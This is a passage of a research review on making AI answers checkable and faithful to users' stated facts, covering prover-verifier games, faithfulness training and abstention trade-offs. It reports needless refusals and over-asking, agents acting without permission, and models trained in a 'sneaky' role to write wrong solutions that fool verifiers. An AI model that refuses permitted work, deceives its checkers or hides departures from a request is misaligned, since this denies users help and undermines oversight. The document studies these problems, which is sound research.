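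Changing facts can show that a repayment would matter, but not whether the borrower made one.

A related check, used in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), is to ask a model two questions that can't both have the same answer, without planting hints. If a model answers yes when asked whether one loan costs more than another, and yes again when the loans are swapped, at least one of its explanations can't be the real basis for its answer. The study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

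Reviewers who can edit the chain of thought can also test whether the answer depends on it. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a reviewer changes "compound" to "simple" in the reasoning and the model still answers 11,910.16, the written reasoning did not determine the total.

#### Asking a second model

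A second model could spare the reviewer the work of comparing the answer with the request. Results so far are mixed. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers took six sound dossiers of evidence about computer networks and made four altered copies of each. Each copy had one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Two checkers, running GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones.

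The test was small and used lightweight models, but such a check should find defects of this kind. Cuadron and Gupta's results support the same conclusion, since the ten models that judged finished code in their study were right only slightly more than half the time. The network researchers conclude that fixed rules should catch any defect that someone can define precisely in advance. In the loan example, a rule could recalculate the total from the user's figures, but someone would have to write it for that type of loan. The researchers' own rule-based checker recognizes only the four defects they planted.

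Second opinions worked better in the xv6 project. One agent had spent about two days revising a flawed design for a difficult proof, and telling it to rethink hadn't helped. The researchers asked a second agent to analyse the failed attempts, and it quickly found deep problems. A third found issues that the second had missed. After about ten rounds over a few hours, the first agent completed the proof in a single pass.

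The difference has several possible causes. The xv6 reviewers had to look for problems, while the network checkers had to accept or reject a dossier. The xv6 reviewers also compared the design with the actual code, worked in several rounds, and may have used stronger models. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had no comparison group, so their experience can't show which of these mattered. Still, it suggests asking a second model "where does this answer conflict with the request?" instead of "is this answer acceptable?"

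#### Checking the assumptions mechanically

In formal proofs, software can list some of the assumptions itself. Each time the xv6 agents changed something, an automated job rechecked the proofs and reported every axiom that the main theorem depended on, so an agent couldn't add an axiom to get past a difficulty without it appearing in the report. Few everyday requests are precise enough for this kind of check. Even for xv6, Rocq could confirm that a theorem followed from its assumptions, but not that a theorem about a freshly copied disk was the one the researchers wanted.

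## Can models be trained to give answers that are easier to check?

Training can make a model's answers easier to check, but it usually makes them somewhat less accurate, and nobody seems to have tested whether it makes departures from the user's facts easier to spot. The best evidence comes from school mathematics, where people judged a model's solutions more accurately as the model trained against a small AI checker. In that experiment, people read and judged the answers themselves. Most later studies replaced the human reviewer with another model, so they show only whether an answer contains something a checker could use.

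### Prover-verifier games

When developers reward a model only for correct final answers, its working can become hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones.

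The researchers' remedy was a *prover-verifier game*, adapted from one that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to predict correctness from a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, including those that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
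2. The prover learns to play two roles, which a prompt switches between. In the *helpful* role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the *sneaky* role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The sneaky solutions are then added to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

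The game aims at two properties. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution *z* to problem *x*:

- *Completeness*: for every *x*, the helpful prover's solution is correct and *v*(*x*, *z*) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every *x*, *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0 for any wrong solution *z* from any prover of the same model family.

A reviewer with both properties would have no false alarms on the helpful prover's answers and no misses, even against a model trained to deceive. Real verifiers can only approximate this, and they may lose soundness without much change in their overall accuracy. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, AI judges rejected fewer wrong answers after reading plausible explanations. Their rejection rate for right answers also fell, by about 11 percentage points, so their overall accuracy dropped by less than two points.

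*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends both properties to human reviewers who make mistakes. In its framework, a reviewer makes a series of small checks and rejects the answer as soon as one fails. More checks lower the chance of accepting a wrong answer but raise the chance of rejecting a right one. If the AI always responds adequately and the reviewer carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a right answer is about 77% with five checks (0.95⁵) and 60% with ten (0.95¹⁰). The work is theoretical, with simulations that used only AI models.

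The sneaky role helps train the verifier to detect deliberate deception. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, which resembles the preference training that made errors harder to spot in earlier studies. With a small verifier, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%, although verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool.

The size of the verifier matters too. The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read.

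### Did people find the answers easier to check?

In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 verdicts and excluded four people who did no better than chance. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from the starting model, the model trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover at different rounds.

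People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had the starting model's, although the prover now solved substantially more problems. The game therefore prevented the loss of legibility that came with training for correctness, but it didn't make solutions easier to check than the starting model's.

When half the solutions are correct, someone who accepts every one scores only 50%, so greater trust alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But Kirchner and colleagues report only overall accuracy, without separate miss and false-alarm rates. They also left out problems that a prover always or never solved, about a third of the total in each round.

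The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten people had a minute to judge each one. The share they labelled correctly was fairly high but fell from round to round. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because people saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results. If the decline is real, the training also produces a model that can write wrong answers that are harder to catch, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts.

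One of OpenAI's examples is an off-premise answer. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the third round repeats that Shawna is "three times as old as Aliya", but calculates her age as 3 × 5 = 15 and so gives the father's age as 75 instead of 45. As in the failed restatement of the loan, the wording is correct but the number next to it is wrong.

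### The legibility tax

The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when it is also trained to give answers that are easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the prover-verifier game achieved half of the gain from correctness training, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

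The most likely cause is that the model has to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it. A model might solve more problems by trying several approaches, but a small verifier may not be able to follow them. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to write up the result. They also noticed that the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because it and the sneaky prover shared weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

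Part of the 20-point gap may come from the choice of comparison. The researchers could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee tested the two-model idea in a *decoupled prover-verifier game*. They first trained a solver for correctness, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, but in its sneaky role it received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

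They also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier is required to accept a translation if the solver's answer is right, but not if it is wrong, so a system can be fully checkable and still make mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Standard prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

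The tax nearly disappears, but the design almost guarantees this. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so a translator that copied the whole solution unchanged would score 57.0%. Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they ran no human test of whether people find them easier to check, which is the more important question.

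The standard game probably reduces accuracy less than the 22.3% result suggests. Kim and Lee's version kept 27% of the gain from correctness training [(22.3 − 9.6) / (57.0 − 9.6)], while the original kept about half. Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training methods, and stopped in the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They say that letting the prover reason before writing its solution might also reduce the loss of accuracy. Both of their models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen2-1.5B, are small and old, and all the problems were school mathematics.

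One of their examples shows that a shorter solution can be harder to check. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver wrote 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator listed the 42 and the 126 and then answered 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator showed the same two steps but answered 126. A reader has to supply the missing step to see which answer is right.

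### Larger models and human checkers

More accurate models tend to write reasoning that is less useful to weaker models, though the correlation is weak (−0.39). Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models part of the reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for usefulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. The test used only reasoning that had led to correct answers, so it did not measure how often weak models caught a bad solution.

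In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 models with about 14 billion parameters each. They cut off a model's reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three other models finish it. The more often those models reached the first model's answer, the more reward it earned. This training alone lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3 and 2.2 for Phi-4. Also rewarding correctness during this training didn't solve the problem, but separate training on the final answers left both models more accurate than at the start. They were still 1.0 and 1.6 points less accurate than versions trained only for correctness.

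The gain in legibility was also small. An AI rater's average score for Qwen3 rose from about 93 to 94. The reward could even backfire, because it depends on agreement, not correctness. If the loan solution assumes compound interest in its first lines, the other models will probably all arrive at 11,910.16 euros and the first model will earn full reward.

A method called tandem training does require a correct answer. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a stronger and a weaker model write each solution together, with a coin toss before each word to decide which model wrote it. The stronger model soon stopped using a notation that the weaker one did not use, and the share of answers containing it fell from 99% to 0%. Accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, but it fell by a similar amount when the stronger model trained alone, so the handovers were probably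 not the cause. The abandoned notation repeated each calculation in brackets, which might have helped a human checker.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the clearest recent result with people. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers trained a model to simulate people's decisions, then used the simulation to train an LLM to write explanations. People were right 63.8% of the time with these explanations and 50.2% with the text alone. Five other kinds of explanation made people better at recognizing human writing, but none raised their accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%.

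The study also gives a reason to be careful about using AI verifiers in place of people. On the explanations from before training, an AI stand-in scored 76.4% while people were close to chance. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions easier for a small model to check were also easier for people. This pattern may hold for school mathematics but fail for tasks where people and models rely on different clues.

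### Would easier checking reveal the premises?

None of these studies tested premise disclosure, so we have to infer its likely effects from how the training works. The game could help when a solution departs from the stated facts in a way that changes the answer. In a mathematics problem, the answer key normally follows the stated facts, so a solution that uses compound interest when the problem specifies simple interest would count as wrong. A sneaky prover might write "simple interest" above a compound interest calculation, and the verifier would have to learn to check the calculation against the label.

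However, the prover is rewarded for showing a premise only if doing so raises the verifier's score, because the verifier learns to predict whether the final answer is correct. "I assumed no repayments" might lower the score if the verifier has learned to associate such remarks with doubtful answers. Fine-tuning on highlighted answers teaches a model to mark the user's facts, whereas the game doesn't prescribe a format. The game also doesn't penalize a deviation that leaves the final number unchanged, such as compounding the interest on a one-year loan.

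A translator could remove a solver's disclosure. Suppose the solver wrote, "'Simple' probably just means no fees, so I'll compound." The translator could drop that sentence, present only the calculation and still count as faithful, because Kim and Lee checked only whether the final answer matched. They instructed the translator to keep the same reasoning, but the reward didn't depend on whether it did.

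The reward also favours fairly convincing translations of wrong answers. Training compared four translations of each solution. If the solver was wrong, a translation that kept the wrong answer earned between about −1.7 and 0 when the verifier scored it above average, and −2 when the verifier scored it below average. Researchers could test whether this hides deviations by planting some in a solver's working and counting how many a reader can still find after translation.

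Rewarding disclosure directly has had mixed results. Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning a hint that had changed their answer. Mentions rose by an average of 12.6 points for Qwen3 and 8.9 for Phi-4, but accuracy fell by about 4.5 points. Qwen3's answers also depended less on its written reasoning after training. Software detected the mentions by searching for certain words, so the models may have learned, in part, to use those words.

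Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a more promising reward, which they used on a large model that writes mathematical proofs. After each proof, the model assesses its own work. A verifier scores the proof, and a further check determines whether the problems in the self-assessment are real. For output in the right format, the reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-assessment

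Each term ranges from 0 to 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the model claims it is perfect, but 0.24 if the model describes the flaws accurately. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Without such training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. After the training, it typically identified the real problems in proofs it couldn't complete.

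A similar reward might teach a model to report where it departed from a request, with a second model confirming that each reported departure was real. The second model would need different training from Shao and colleagues' verifier, which checks whether a proof is rigorous, not whether an answer keeps to what the user wrote.

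## Does training for premise fidelity make models less helpful?

Training models to keep to their premises usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary questions by a few percentage points, and sometimes not at all. The larger risk is that a model learns to refuse questions it could have answered. How likely this is depends heavily on the mix of training examples and the size of the rewards.

Training could make a model less helpful by causing more mistakes on ordinary tasks, more needless refusals or questions, slower or longer answers, or lower ratings from users. Accepting false premises also makes a model less helpful, so training can improve some of these measures. The evidence covers what models do before and during disclosure, the first step of the chain. Most of the studies trained models to follow a supplied text or to decline when a fact was missing, which is different from training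 them to flag a deviation.

### Accuracy on ordinary tasks

A model may ignore a text that contradicts a fact it knows well. FaithEval, a benchmark from 2024, tests this with multiple-choice questions about passages that contain false evidence. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o got 96.3% of the questions right without a passage. When given a passage that contradicted the real answer, it followed the passage only 47.5% of the time.

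Their training method, CANOE, teaches models to follow the passage. The researchers took facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write 10,000 questions with short passages. Half of the passages were false, so a model that relied on memory would give the wrong answer. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, a long answer and a short answer, and could earn three points:

1. One point if the short answer matched the passage.
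2. One point if the model could still find that short answer when it saw the long answer instead of the passage.
3. One point for using the right format.

The second point mattered because, with a simpler reward, the model learned to copy phrases from the passage. Asked to simplify a paragraph about the Pokémon games, it replied only "Pocket Monsters Red and Green". Its long answers scored 23.5 for quality, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with the full method.

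CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's FaithEval score from 52.0% to 74.6%, and the model's accuracy without a passage stayed about the same. However, all 11 tasks in the main comparison supply a text, so they provide little evidence about mathematics or programming. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) added a reward for answers that the context supports. The resulting model scored higher on FaithEval than one trained only for accuracy, but its average accuracy was slightly lower.

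In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested general ability more widely. They trained models on pairs of passages that differed only in whether they contained the fact needed to answer a question. They rewarded the models for answering correctly from the complete passage and for writing "I don't know" when the fact was missing.

The researchers conclude that this training doesn't affect general capabilities, but their results are less clear. Qwen3-4B improved from 79.8% to 81.4% on MATH500 and fell from 34.9% to 31.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. The table shows MMLU-Pro scores from separate runs in which the researchers varied the share of training examples that called for an answer.

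| Examples that called for an answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.1% | 29.7% | 34.9% |
| 0% | 34.2% | 29.0% | 30.9% |
| 25% | 36.4% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| 50% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 32.3% |
| 75% | 35.9% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| 100% | 36.6% | 30.3% | 35.7% |

All three models scored lowest after training only on "I don't know" responses and highest after training only on answers. Training models to decline may therefore carry over to questions that come without a passage, though the effect is small for the Llama models.

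Tong and colleagues trained models to respond better to problems with a missing fact. They made 120,000 such problems by changing a necessary condition in solvable ones, then mixed them with complete problems so that about 30% of the training set had something missing. On the incomplete problems, the model earned:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Gives a formula with the unknown left open | 0.6 |
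| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact silently | −1.0 |

Qwen3-8B trained for premise fidelity scored 51.7 on the researchers' missing-premise test, compared with 8.7 for a copy trained only on complete problems. Both versions were far better at mathematics than the starting model, but the first improved slightly less: its accuracy was 2.4 points lower than the copy's on GSM8K and 0.8 points lower on MATH500. The missing-premise scores may overstate the method's benefit, because the test sorts responses into the same five categories as the reward used in training.

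Rewarding only refusal was worse on both tests. The model scored 48.7 on the missing-premise test, and its GSM8K score fell by 5.8 points. At least in this experiment, teaching a model to ask or to leave the unknown open harmed performance less than teaching it to refuse.

### Needless refusals

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, started with a two-sentence instruction telling the model to answer if the question contained enough information and otherwise to abstain. They then trained the model to behave as if it always had this instruction. A frozen copy of the model received the instruction and acted as a teacher, while the model in training attempted the problem without it. At each point in the attempt, training reduced the difference between the two:

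*D* = Σ *π*(*v*) × log[*π*(*v*) / *τ*(*v*)]

Here *π*(*v*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the next token *v*, and *τ*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for the same token. *D* is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

The training used a single problem, which asked for the cost of a 36-minute phone call but left out the rate for the first 16 minutes. Ten small updates were enough to change how Qwen3-4B responded to questions on mathematics, history and science:

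| Version | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Original with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| After training, without the instruction | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

The percentages imply about 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions. On those counts, training led to roughly 158 more justified refusals and 12 fewer correct answers. The 11 needless refusals could account for nearly all of the drop in correct answers.

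Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If their share is *u*, training increases the number of appropriate responses when:

39.1 × *u* > 3.5 × (1 − *u*), so *u* > 8.2%

Compared with adding the instruction, training gains 11.3 points on unanswerable questions and loses 3.2 on answerable ones, so the threshold rises to about 22%. Both thresholds would be lower if an invented answer did more harm than a needless refusal. The instruction may be the better choice for users whose questions are mostly complete.

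Training could also reduce helpfulness more than it did with the phone problem. Li and Gu trained the model on two other unanswerable problems, which their selection method ranked in the middle. On answerable questions, the model then declined to answer 6.5% and 6.8% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 82.6% and 80.3%.

Poorly matched training examples can do much more damage. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answerable questions about single passages and unanswerable questions that required several passages. The model then declined 95.6% of the answerable questions that required several passages and answered 83.2% of the unanswerable questions about single passages. It had apparently learned to recognize the type of question instead of checking whether a fact was missing.

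With training on matched pairs, unsupported answers to questions about several passages fell from 56.6% to 18.1%, while needless refusals rose only from 6.5% to 10.6%. The equivalent for premise disclosure would be to train on pairs of requests that differ in a single fact, such as a loan request with and without the interest rate.

The size of the reward for refusing also matters. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for information before answering. When training started from scratch, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led agents to refuse 99.9% of the time. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 5%. An agent with little initial skill could easily be below that threshold, and once it refuses everything, it has no chance to improve.

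Models may also decline to answer because the question gives them that option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models that could choose "Unknown" as an answer abstained on 34.5% of answerable questions. Training them to follow instructions raised both their accuracy and their rate of needless abstention, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the extra abstentions.

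### Accepting false premises

A low refusal rate can be a bad sign. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, but it invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. Three comparable small models invented answers to roughly 7% to 26% of the same false-premise questions.

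When Zhang and colleagues told 39 models to answer only from a supplied passage, 35 of them answered without enough information more often than they refused needlessly. Switching on reasoning increased the rate of unsupported answers in 10 of the 12 Qwen models tested in both modes. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate doubled from 27.9% to 56.6%.

One cause may be training that rewards only correct answers. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed an open model, Tülu, through its training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then got worse when it learned from rewards for answers that software could check. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites *AbstentionBench* as finding that reasoning training degraded abstention by 24%. Training for premise fidelity may therefore partly restore an ability that earlier training weakened.

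*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) suggests that a model's uncertainty about its answer is a poor guide to when it should flag a premise. The study used 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Five models' confidence in their answers separated the two halves little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.58. Asking directly about the premise helped little. Qwen2.5-7B's average score for premise soundness was 0.93 on the sound questions and 0.84 on the others.

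*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained only to resist misleading hints may learn to distrust all context. The method therefore adds examples in which the context is correct or irrelevant. A model that flags premises would need similar examples, or it might question facts that the user got right, as the reasoning model already did when it treated "permanently infertile" as a mistake.

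### Length and time

Models can save time by recognizing that a fact is missing, because they often write thousands of tokens trying to answer without it. Li and Gu's training cut Qwen3-4B's average reasoning on unanswerable questions from 4,524 tokens to 2,117. The instruction alone cut it to 1,647, so the training wasn't needed to make responses faster.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes this saving in the reward. The researchers find the first sentence in which the model identifies the missing information and count most of what follows as redundant. If a model notices the gap in sentence 5 and continues to sentence 100, about 95% of its reasoning is wasted. A reward like this would discourage the long attempts DeepSeek R1 made to reconcile contradictions in a problem. It could also discourage useful checking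 if the model misread the request and the information wasn't missing.

These savings are in the tokens the model uses to reason. They don't make up for interrupting the user, who still has to spend time reading a flag or answering a question.

### When the user's fact is wrong

Premise fidelity can conflict with the user's interests. If the user types "simple interest" but the loan contract specifies compound interest, the faithful answer understates the debt, while a silent correction hides the change of premise from the user. The model could avoid both problems by writing, "At simple interest you owe 11,800 euros. Check your contract, because with yearly compounding it would be 11,910.16."

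Training for faithfulness doesn't necessarily encourage that answer. CANOE gives full marks to a model that repeats a false passage without comment. A long answer that added the real fact might lose a point, because the model must be able to recover the passage's version from the answer. Tong and colleagues' penalty for stating an assumption makes sense when any number is possible, but it could teach a model to withhold a useful answer when the assumption is obvious, such as that an interest rate is yearly.

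*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to follow a refusal with a clarification, which is more informative than a bare refusal. None of these methods rewards a model for both answering and flagging, so they give only a rough idea of how much such training would reduce helpfulness. Shao and colleagues come closer in their work on mathematical proofs, where they reward the model for describing real flaws in its own work.

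*MisleadQA* (2026) shows that strict obedience can make models less helpful. The researchers instructed models to answer only from applicable context, not to correct it with outside knowledge, and to abstain if it was missing or contradictory. When the only text supplied was inapplicable, misled answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models mostly abstained, as instructed. Even with an accurate text, correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

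Another option is to let the user choose between the two aims. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a system with a strict mode that follows the supplied text and a truth mode that favours real-world facts. The system doesn't retrain the model but adjusts its choice of words as it writes. When the text contradicted reality, strict mode gave the text's answer 90.1% of the time and truth mode gave the real one 73.7% of the time. Correcting the text more aggressively helped with misleading texts but made the model worse at using reliable ones.

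The conflict may be less important when the user only wants information put into words. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), nine models turned data into sentences. False data made the sentences less faithful by only 0.049 points, about 1% of the scale. With a different AI judge, the drop was three to four times higher, so this estimate is uncertain. The contrast with FaithEval is plausible because a question can prompt a model to recall a competing answer, while a request to describe data is less likely to do so.

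### What users complain about

Users object both to agents that act without asking and to agents that ask too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of agents failing to carry out a task as the user expected. The agent took a consequential step without asking in 276 of these reports (4.2%), and stopped to ask when it should have continued in 81 (1.2%).

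The ratio of more than three to one doesn't show which problem is more common. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between the number of Reddit reports about a failure and the share of users who had experienced it. People may not bother to post about an unnecessary question.

The survey's severity ratings are more useful. Users rated the severity of needless asking at 1.93 out of 5 on average, one of the lowest ratings among 23 kinds of failure. They considered acting without permission more serious and relatively hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and they judged written scenarios, but the ratings suggest that an agent should err toward asking when a step is hard to undo.

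Developers' own instructions to agents suggest a similar conclusion. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, studied 91 files of rules that software engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. Under some rules, the agent should stop and ask when a request is ambiguous or the stakes are high, while under others it should work out what the user wants from the context. One rule combines the two by telling the agent to offer two to four suggested answers with each question, but not to ask if it can find the answer with its tools.

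Some engineers also wanted the agent to challenge a weak request and explain the alternatives. Others banned openings such as "Great" and "Certainly" and asked for direct, technical messages. This suggests they would accept a flag if it was brief and important. The rules come from one company and reflect what engineers asked for in mid-2025, not what helped them catch errors.

### Would raters reward a flag?

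Preference training could remove flags if raters find them annoying. Suppose raters compare two versions of each answer, one with a flag and one without. The flag matters in 5% of cases, and raters notice this half the time and then always choose the flagged version. Otherwise they choose it only 40% of the time. The flagged version then wins:

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.975 × 0.4 = 41.5% of comparisons

A model that can't distinguish the cases where a flag matters would learn to leave it out. In those cases, though, the flagged version wins 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the time, so a model that could identify them would learn to flag them. The numbers are invented, but they show why the weak link between confidence and false premises is a problem for training as well as for disclosure.

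The available evidence on raters is indirect. Steyvers and colleagues found that phrases such as "I am not sure" made readers less confident in an answer, which might lead them to rate it lower. But models tested in *AbstentionBench* mostly got better at abstaining during preference training, so such training doesn't always remove caution. A refusal is easier to notice than a caveat within a long answer, and raters may treat the two differently.

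Human ratings of more faithful models are scarce. Si and colleagues had three doctoral students compare 90 long answers from before and after CANOE training. They report that the training reduced unfaithful statements while maintaining quality. The comparison covered summaries, simplified texts and answers to questions, but not warnings about a user's mistakes.

Written rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec let developers reward flags that individual raters might dislike. A rater who noticed the unstated compounding and applied the Spec's rule against hiding conflicts would have to mark the loan answer down, even if it was more pleasant to read.
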